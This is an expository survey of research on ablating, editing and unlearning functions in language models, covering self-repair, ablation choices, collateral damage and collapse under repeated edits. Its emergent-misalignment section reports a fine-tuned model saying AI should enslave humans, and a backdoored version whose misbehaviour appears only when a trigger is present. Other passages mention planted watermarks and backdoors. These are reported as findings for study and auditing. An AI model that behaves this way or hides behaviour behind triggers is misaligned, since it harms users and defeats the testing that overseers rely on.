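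Opposition between layers is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in five of seven families of open models. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer could switch from opposing that output to reinforcing it. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, where other researchers have found self-repair, so opposition between layers cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

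Backups and released opposition can also occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads copy information from earlier in the text. After the removals, backup heads responded more strongly, and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. Blocking only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups must have been responding to something else that changed when the retrieval heads were removed.

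### When one part covers for another

Whatever the mechanism, a part can look useless because the model compensates for its loss. Suppose parts A and B each supply 0.95 of a signal, and a later block gives the right answer a score of

10 × min(1, A + B)

The best wrong answer has a score of 6.

| Part removed | A + B | Score of the right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 10 | Right |
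| A | 0.95 | 9.5 | Right |
| B | 0.95 | 9.5 | Right |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

Removing either part alone lowers performance by 0.5 points. Removing both lowers it by 10, ten times the sum of the single losses. A developer who tested each part separately and then deleted all the ones that seemed harmless would destroy the function. The order of removal also changes how important each part appears, because whichever is removed second seems to account for 9.5 of the 10 points.

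Real models can behave much like this. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports ten training runs of a transformer on a sorting task. Removing certain parts one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one run, removing them one at a time raised accuracy slightly on average, but removing them together cut it from 73% to zero.

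The best-known case in a language model is GPT-2 small's completion of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one, and that removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head on its own.

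GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than nine quadrillion groups of eleven, so nobody can test every group. Gong and colleagues instead remove the main heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters:

growth = effect of ablating a head after the main heads are gone − its effect in the intact model

In the example above, removing A gives B a growth of 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, while a part with no role in the task would have a growth of zero. The method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen head about 94% of the time. The best score based on the intact model alone does so about 67% of the time. But the method needs a known set of main heads to start from. When it started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it ranked the backup higher 40% of the time.

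Ahmad and colleagues dispute what these backups are. In the same GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal in the intact model. If they are right, developers might be able to find compensating parts before deleting anything. In their four larger models, how closely the main neurons' weights aligned with those of a later part helped predict how strongly that part would respond.

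### What replaces the removed part

An ablation also has to replace the missing output with something. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value that means "nothing here". For example, if a head writes 7 along some direction for the current prompt, the replacement could be its average of 5 or the 2 it writes for another prompt.

| Ablation | Replacement | Change in the example | What it removes |
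|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −7 | The head's average output and its response to the prompt |
| Average (or mean) | 5 | −2 | Only the response to the prompt |
| Resampled | 2 | −5 | The response to this prompt, which it replaces with the response to another |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest error | Depends on the model | The response to the prompt, with as little other disruption as a constant allows |

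*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. During training, this head always wrote something to the stream, usually around 5, and later layers adapted to that. Setting its output to zero can put the stream in a state that no text would produce and that later layers were not trained to handle. The model may then fail because those layers react badly to unfamiliar input, even if the head contributed nothing to the task. Massive activations are an extreme case, since zeroing them ruins a model while replacing them with their averages changes almost nothing.

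Zeroing can mislead in the other direction too. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer, where only normalisation could change in response. This sometimes raised the correct token's score, even where the head had been helping.

The other replacements also have problems. An average may be a value that the head never produces, and a resampled output may conflict with the rest of the prompt. Averages can also do more damage than zeros, as Morcos and colleagues found in an image classifier. This is probably because the classifier's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so later layers had often received zeros in training.

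The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion. Researchers often test a circuit, a set of parts thought to produce some behaviour, by ablating everything outside it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a small effect suggesting that circuits specialise in the kind of input used to find them. The effect was statistically significant in every model under resampled ablation and in none under average ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it changed direction. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampled ablation to find circuits for a code-documentation task. When the researchers switched to average ablation, a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one of the same size in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

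The right replacement for a head's output depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who plans to delete the head should replace its output with zeros, because deletion has the same effect. Averages or resampled outputs are better for finding out what information the head carries. None of these replacements shows whether a model could have learned the task without the head. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared ablating a component with retraining the network without it, and in some networks the measured effects differed by roughly a factor of ten.

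### A failure does not name a function

Removing a part doesn't show what it was doing, even when the resulting failure is clean and repeatable. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. One was the lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain and look for what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time in a simulation and checked whether it could still run each of three video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. By the usual reasoning, these would be "Donkey Kong transistors", but a transistor does something far simpler, such as one step in an addition, which the other games happened not to need.

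The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If ablating a head ruins translation and leaves two other tasks intact, the head may still do something general that those two tasks don't require. Testing more tasks helps, and developers can do this easily. They also have complete access to the network, as Jonas and Kording had to the chip. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers can read every value in a network and intervene on any of them, which is impossible in a brain. But that access did not prevent the wrong inference about the chip, so it won't by itself prevent one about a network.

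The comparison is limited because engineers designed the chip and could check a proposed function against its plans, whereas a trained network has no such plans. Self-repair may also entirely hide a part's importance in a network. The chip study is therefore evidence that lesions can suggest a false function, but a poor guide to how often they do so in language models.

### Finding a fact and editing it

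In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating the part of a model that holds a fact shows where to edit the model to change that fact. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs at a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns:

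tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect is 0.5. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

The researchers then used ROME, a weight-editing method, to make the model give a false answer. They edited different layers in turn and measured success by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability each edit achieved:

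rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Layers with a high tracing effect did not reliably have high rewrite scores, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer, regardless of which fact was edited, explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13).

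ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little difference between most layers for tracing to predict. But the finding held up with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where scores varied more. Across all of these, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the stream. If so, a successful edit shows that the layer is a good place to change the answer, not that the fact was stored there.

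Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing the output is a poor way to choose where to edit, but they found that it helps to distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the later layers that turn it into an answer. Output tracing tends to pick out the later layers, and editing those can leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question may still retrieve it.

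To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations at each layer. The model was adding the sport to the stream at the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLP blocks in those layers. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned parts chosen by output tracing, parts chosen at random, and the whole model.

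Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. These edits also resisted attempts to retrain the models on the old facts and caused fewer side effects. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

Both results can be true because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit produced the new answer, while Guo and colleagues also checked whether the old one was still available. Guo and colleagues' improvement required knowing how the model recalls facts, and they had to identify the lookup layers by hand. Their classifier method worked for athletes because there were only three sports to predict. For a broader set of facts, they had to trace the connections between MLP blocks and the parts that produce the answer.

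## What else changes when one function is removed?

Even a well-aimed edit can cause collateral damage, which is the loss or change of any function that the developer did not mean to alter. The extent of the damage depends on how much the target shares with the rest of the model. The simplest kind of sharing is an overlap between two directions.

### Overlapping directions

Removing a direction costs an overlapping concept the square of the overlap, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If r is the removed direction, s is the concept's direction and c is their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them), the share of the signal that a later part still reads along s is

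s · (s − c r) = 1 − c²

| Overlap c | Signal left | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.9997 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 49% |

Two random directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, or 1/64, which is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. If concepts lay along random directions, a developer could delete one and hardly affect the others. Even deleting 100 would remove only about 2.4% of each remaining concept's signal. But the squared overlaps add up, so deleting ten directions at right angles to one another, each overlapping a concept by 0.3, would remove 90% of that concept's signal.

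The loss is also larger when the removed concept is active at the same time. With both concepts at strength 1, the reading along s is 1 + c before the edit and 1 − c² after it, so a fraction of 1 − c remains. The edit therefore removes 30% of the reading at an overlap of 0.3 and 70% at an overlap of 0.7. Part of the lost reading was interference from the removed concept, but the later layers were trained with that interference present and may rely on it.

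The directions a model learns for concepts are not random, because training shapes each one by its effect on predictions. Related concepts make many of the same next words likely, so one would expect their directions to overlap. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers indirect support. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An edit strong enough to remove the fact would probably disturb the related concepts too. Kim and colleagues found a more direct example, a backdoor direction that overlapped with the directions for refusal.

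Two functions can also share a part when their subjects are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who deleted this neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken its recall of the Gospel's author, though other neurons might still supply the name.

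The formula describes the strength of a signal, which is only loosely related to behaviour. A 9% loss may change nothing if later layers still receive enough signal, or it may change the answer if two candidate answers were nearly tied. The formula also covers only concepts that a model stores as directions and reads in this simple way. For anything more complicated, researchers have to make the edit and test for damage.

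### Deleting the weights used for recitation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (October 2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire tried to stop language models from reciting passages of their training text word for word, which can violate copyright or privacy. They looked for a way to find the weights responsible without listing every passage that a model had memorised.

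Their method ranks parts of a weight matrix by loss curvature. Loss is the model's prediction error. If someone nudges a trained model's weights by a small amount ε in some direction, the loss rises by roughly

½ κ ε²

where κ is the curvature in that direction. High curvature means that even a small nudge does a lot of harm.

Earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a model that has stored an exact passage easily loses it when its weights change. Merullo and colleagues pointed out that averaging curvature over many texts reverses this. Suppose one component of the weights has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 passages, while another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised passage and zero on the other 999. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the component that serves the memorised passage ranks lower. Averaging therefore tends to rank components that the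 model uses on many texts above those it uses on few.

Computing the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded two things for each matrix W: the vectors entering it, and how sensitive the loss was to each of its outputs. From the first record they obtained a set of input directions v_j, and from the second a set of output directions u_i. They could then write the matrix as a sum of components:

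W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

Each component reads the input along v_j and writes to the output along u_i, with strength C_ij. Its estimated curvature is

λ_i × μ_j

where μ_j is the average squared size of the input along v_j, and λ_i is the average squared sensitivity of the loss to the output along u_i. A component ranks low if its input is usually weak or its output rarely matters.

The edit keeps components in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. If the share were 60% and five components had curvatures of 45, 20, 15, 12 and 8, it would keep the first two. The researchers applied the 60% threshold to OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. In layers 23, 24 and 25, they edited the two matrices in each MLP block that carry the stream into the neurons.

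To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The model recited 99.9% of the passages before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. Exact recitation of famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used in developing the edit, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. It did nearly as well on the ordinary passages, with the model reciting 6.0% of them, but the model also recited 60.0% of the quotations.

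Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, or by 20%. The losses on particular tasks were very uneven.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and maths problems | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

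Some loss of facts is easy to understand, since the model has memorised them, even if it can express each one in many ways. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on who runs a company, one of the least common kinds of fact in the test, but barely changed on a country's largest city. This fits the ranking, because few training texts use the components that support a rare fact.

The edit unexpectedly damaged arithmetic. The ranking does not identify what a component does, and the aim of stopping recitation gave no reason to expect that arithmetic would suffer more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model worked out, in identical words, that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original answered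 260, and the edited model answered 220.

On a harder benchmark, maths scores fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science scores barely changed, going from 26.1% to 26.3%. An edit can therefore damage one skill without damaging another that people would expect to go with it. A developer who saw that logical reasoning was intact might reasonably but wrongly have assumed that the model could still add.

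Merullo and colleagues partly explained the pattern by measuring how strongly different texts activated the components. At layer 22, the lower half of the ranking responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Arithmetic and factual questions resembled memorised text, and logic problems resembled ordinary text. The more closely a task resembled memorised text, the more the edit damaged it. If this holds for other edits, developers might be able to predict which tasks a deletion will harm before they make it. So far, the explanation has only been applied after the fact, to a handful of tasks.

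It also leaves open why arithmetic uses these components. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may have a general method of calculation that depends on precise, seldom-used components, in which case the edit destroyed that method along with the recitation. The researchers say they can only speculate. It is also uncertain whether the result in language models depends on curvature. A simpler edit, which ranks components by their size in the matrix and needs no text, cut recitation to 3.0% of ordinary passages and 17.5% of quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49.

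Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that the researchers had trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorising them. The curvature-based edit cut the share of these pictures that received the memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%. As a side effect, it raised accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%, while the simpler edit raised it to 67.8%.

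Apparent improvements also need checking. Merullo and colleagues describe a logic problem that the original OLMo model got wrong and the edited model got right. In its working, the edited model repeated the original's mistake about what "not true" means, but it also changed "or" to "and", which happened to produce the right answer.

### Narrower removals

Other researchers report that they removed a function with little collateral damage. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, assume that a capability is spread thinly across many matrices, and that no single head or layer contains it. They therefore made a very small change to every attention and MLP matrix in Llama-3.2-1B:

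W′ = W + 8BA

A has only two rows and B only two columns, so the change to each matrix depends on two directions in the input and changes the output along two directions. Training adjusts only A and B, not the original weights.

The training is meant to make the model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, when asked to translate "hello" into French, the model should give "bonjour" and "adios" the same probability. The training also penalises any effect the added matrices have on general text. The method therefore looks for a change that damages only the target, whereas Goodfire's edit deleted whatever ranked low.

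| Target | Fall in target accuracy | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Average on 24 tasks (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | 0.47 |
| Completing sentences like the one about Mary and John | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| Analogies | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.48 |

For comparison, the researchers used eight other methods to find the components most important to each target, then disrupted those components with noise. On the sentences like the one about Mary and John, this raised perplexity to between 19.7 and 210 and cut the average on the 24 tasks to 0.25 or lower. Adding noise is a crude way to suppress a function, so part of SCALPEL's advantage comes from training the edit. But the comparison shows that suppressing the same target can do little or great damage to the rest of the model, depending on the method.

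Fu and colleagues tested for damage on 24 tasks, ranging from summarising to mathematical computation, but used only about 50 questions for each and report only the average score. If the model had fallen from 0.50 to zero on one task, the average would have dropped by only 0.02, which is within the range of the losses in the table. The tests could easily have missed a failure as specific as the one in the sheep problem.

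The evidence that the targets were gone is also weak. The test sets for the 24 tasks hold about 20 to 40 questions each, so a fall of 0.20 in accuracy is only four to eight questions. The results also varied erratically with the size of the change. Accuracy on common sense fell by 0.21 with two directions per matrix, but by 0.03 with one, four or eight. Fu and colleagues also tried to remove common sense from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Target accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.38, and average accuracy on the 24 tasks never fell by more than 0.03. These losses of the target capability were partial, so the collateral damage may have been low partly because much of the target remained.

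In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed their targets more completely. The developer describes something the model should stop expressing, such as the claim that it is Qwen, and a second language model judges whether each answer still expresses it. When an answer does, the method finds the word that reveals it and uses the J-lens to score how strongly each head, neuron or expert pushes toward that word. It then subtracts the component's push in comparable answers without the target, so components that push toward many words regardless of content don't score highly.

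The method then tries setting the highest-scoring components to zero, and keeps a change if it fixes at least one bad answer without increasing the total number of bad answers. It repeats this until no test answer expresses the target. This often takes several rounds because the model can express the same thing in more than one way. When the researchers switched off the components that produced "Qwen", the model named its maker, Alibaba, instead, so they also had to find the components behind that answer.

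A second stage limits the damage by switching components back on, starting with those that contributed least to the target, as long as the target stays removed and the model does no worse on ten general prompts. The researchers then ran three standard benchmarks. The most sensitive was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The table shows the IFEval scores for some of the removals.

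| Target | Components removed, before and after the second stage | IFEval before the edit | After removal | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark planted in one layer of Qwen | 9, then 1 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| The same watermark planted in three layers | 315, then 148 | 79.5 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen's claims about its identity | 115, then 38 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen's claims about its context length | 9, then 9 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
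| GLM's false claim to be Claude | 23, then 4 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| GLM's claims about its context length, with written reasoning | 64, then 32 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |

The watermark was a behaviour that the researchers had trained into the model. Whenever a certain phrase appeared, the model would answer "yes" when asked whether two different strings were equal. Because the researchers knew which neurons they had trained, they could check whether the edit removed those neurons. With the watermark in one layer, the final edit removed a single neuron, one of the eight they had trained. With the watermark in three layers, the first stage removed 35 times as many components, and even after the second stage the model had lost 15 points on IFEval. The side effects of removing a function can therefore depend more on how it is arranged inside the model than on what it does.

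Removing refusals of one kind of request was also costly, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the entanglement of refusal with general capability.

The ten general prompts did not reliably detect the damage. After the researchers removed Qwen's claims about its identity, the model passed all ten, but its IFEval score fell by more than seven points. The measured damage also varied by benchmark. Removing the three-layer watermark initially lowered the IFEval score by 25 points but lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by only about two.

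The two studies are compatible with Goodfire's. Fu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues each chose a specific target and accounted for side effects during the edit. In Goodfire's study, Merullo and colleagues removed a whole class of little-used components and found the damage afterward. But neither of the other two studies reports separate scores for arithmetic or rare facts, the abilities that Goodfire's edit damaged most, so similar losses are possible despite their low averages.

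*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) describes an unlearning method that tries to avoid changing shared structure. The method identifies directions that are common across a model's activations and learning signals, then removes them from the unlearning update before applying it, so that the update mainly changes what is specific to the unwanted facts. In the overlap formula, this aims to reduce c before the edit. Other unlearning methods are less selective, and Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that several damaged performance on unrelated text as well as on the cybersecurity text they targeted.

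### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning gives developers even less control over side effects, because the training process determines how the weights change. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them.

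The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did. The training examples contained no such answers.

Two comparisons help identify the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the change. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, did not change this way either. The assistant's code was the same in that version, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. The difference was the implied intention of an assistant that hands over flawed code without a warning. A developer who judged the training data only by the skill it teaches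 would have no reason to expect such different results.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong with the model.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's activations on text unrelated to the training examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. Simple tools could identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the differences, even when the input was random text. The paper warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. The same caution applies to emergent misalignment, because thousands of examples that all teach the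 same behavior may change a model more than a varied set would.

These broad effects may occur because fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached this conclusion about fine-tuning in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning and looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour. Their models included examples of emergent misalignment, backdoors and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

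This would help explain how a narrow set of examples can have broad effects. If training on insecure code strengthens neurons the model already used to represent harmful intent, those neurons may also influence its answers on other subjects. Shone and Dunlap's finding makes this explanation plausible, but it does not show that every case of emergent misalignment works this way.

Reuse can help auditors, since Shone and Dunlap could use the comparison with the earlier version to help find hidden behaviours. It also makes those behaviours harder to remove without side effects, because deleting a reused neuron would remove its original function along with the new behaviour. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main job, which Nanda disputes. Even if Cammarata is right, deletion would still have side effects, because a single job can serve many tasks.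 A developer who still has the earlier weights could instead restore the neuron to its state before fine-tuning, which would preserve its original function as far as the rest of the model has stayed the same.

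## Can a model take many small edits?

Facts change, so a developer who updates a model by editing its weights will have to do it repeatedly. Each edit may pass its own tests while the model gets steadily worse, and a later edit may undo an earlier one. Researchers have measured the effects of repeated edits most thoroughly for single facts, such as which city a building is in.

### How locate-and-edit methods work

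*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a weight-editing method that treats an MLP block as a store of keys and values. When a model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the activations of the block's neurons form a vector k, which is the key. The block's output matrix W converts this key into a value, v = Wk, which can carry facts about the building. The block then adds the value to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes W so that the same key gives a different value.

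1. To find the key k\*, the researchers run about 50 short random texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and average the activations.
2. To find the new value v\*, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the building doesn't turn into something else.
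3. They then solve for a new matrix W′ that gives v\* for k\* and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

Let the columns of K be those other keys, and let the columns of V be their current values. ROME minimises ‖W′K − V‖², the sum of the squared errors, while requiring W′k\* = v\* exactly. The solution is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The residual v\* − Wk\* is the correction needed for the edited key. The matrix C = KKᵀ records how strongly and in what combinations the neurons respond to ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it once, from a sample of Wikipedia.

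Suppose a block has two neurons, and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means the first neuron is far more active in ordinary text. If k\* = (1, 1), the formula adds 0.1 of the correction to the first neuron's output vector and 0.9 to the second's. The edited key receives the whole correction. A text that activates only the first neuron receives a tenth of it, and a text that activates only the second receives nine tenths. ROME's formula puts the larger share on the second neuron because texts that activate it are rare.

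ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many together and spreads the change over several layers, which allowed about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods pursue the same two aims, but MEMIT tolerates a small error in the new values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write this least-squares problem as

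minimise λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here Δ is the change to the weights, K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and desired values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values to preserve. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each aim counts. With both set to 1, the solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Both methods use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, although Hase and colleagues found it a poor guide.

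Editing a fact often leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged. For example, MEMIT has to edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. This is unsurprising because the formula attaches the new value to the key for Tim Cook, and a question that begins with Apple produces a different key.

### Why the damage adds up

In the two-neuron example, the common key received a tenth of one correction. Suppose 100 edits each add a tenth of their correction to the common key's value, and the corrections have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The errors partly cancel, but their sum typically has length 0.1 × √100 = 1. The value has then moved as far as a deliberate edit would move it, although each edit moved it by only 0.1. If all the corrections pointed the same way, the error would be ten times larger.

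Edits also disturb one another. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B. Without protection for earlier edits, each new update typically acted nine times as strongly on the keys of all earlier edits combined as on its own keys.

Liu, Liu and colleagues worked out how large the weights can become, depending on how a method treats earlier edits.

| Treatment of earlier edits | Upper limit on the added weight after t edits | Limit at 10,000 edits, relative to one edit |
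|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Proportional to t | 10,000 times |
| Protects their keys during each new edit | Proportional to 1 + ln t | About 10 times |
| Solves for all edits so far together | Constant | The same |

The logarithm arises because each protected key restricts the next update. The size limit on the t-th update is roughly 1/t of the limit on the first, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t grows like ln t.

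These limits assume that keys and residuals stay within a fixed size. This assumption fails near collapse, because damaged weights can produce larger keys and residuals, which lead to larger edits. In one test of MEMIT with protection for earlier edits, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell sharply.

The statistics that protect other knowledge also become outdated, because developers usually compute them once, on the unedited model. An edit to layer 4 changes the input to layers 5 to 8, so the keys in those layers drift away from the ones the method is protecting. Statistics taken from Wikipedia may also give little protection to coding and refusal, because Wikipedia contains little code and few requests that a model ought to refuse.

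Two papers examine how repeated edits change a model's weight matrices. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that they distort a matrix's dominant singular directions, along which the matrix has its largest effect. The model's general abilities depend on these directions. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly a matrix's weight vectors are spread across different directions. Performance dropped whenever this spread changed abruptly. Although this is a correlation, developers could use such changes as a warning sign, which they can compute from the weights alone.

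### When edited models collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes an early test of editing facts in GPT-J one at a time. Under both ROME and MEMIT, neighbouring facts changed more and more as the edits accumulated. The model also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many under ROME as under MEMIT. New ROME edits kept succeeding until the model abruptly broke down, so a developer who checked only the latest edit would have had no warning.

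*AlphaEdit* (2024) was a major improvement and was tested with up to 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) largely confirmed its results. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 99.3% of cases, but the score for neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. When the study continued to 10,000 edits, performance degraded after about 5,000. The model's general abilities and its handling of requests it should refuse both declined, although the edits concerned ordinary facts.

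Liu, Liu and colleagues saw AlphaEdit fail sooner, after about 2,000 edits. They edited one fact at a time, while Suresh and Hariharan edited 100 at a time, so their 5,000 facts took only 50 updates. The number of separate updates may therefore matter more than the number of facts edited.

The fastest collapses occurred when Liu, Zhang and colleagues edited whole passages of text in Qwen2.5-7B. Two existing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, brought accuracy to near zero on tests of sentiment, grammar and paraphrase within 100 edits. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.4% to below 10%. A third method, MOSE, lasted longer on some tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 45.5% after 200 edits and to 4.0% after 500. Guessing between that test's two possible answers would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that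 the model had stopped giving usable answers. However, a passage holds more than one fact, so 100 of these edits involve more information than 100 ROME-style edits.

Making all the edits at once keeps one update from disturbing the next, but it may not prevent collapse. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) edited up to 10,000 facts together in Llama-2-7B. The table shows the percentage of new facts that the model gave correctly and the percentage of its other answers about the same subjects that did not change.

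| Method | Measure | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | New facts correct | 93.2 | 78.7 | 38.1 |
| MEMIT | Other answers unchanged | 30.0 | 27.2 | 17.3 |
| AlphaEdit | New facts correct | 97.6 | 94.0 | 12.1 |
| AlphaEdit | Other answers unchanged | 64.9 | 35.0 | 2.0 |
| Latent Knowledge Scalpel | New facts correct | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |
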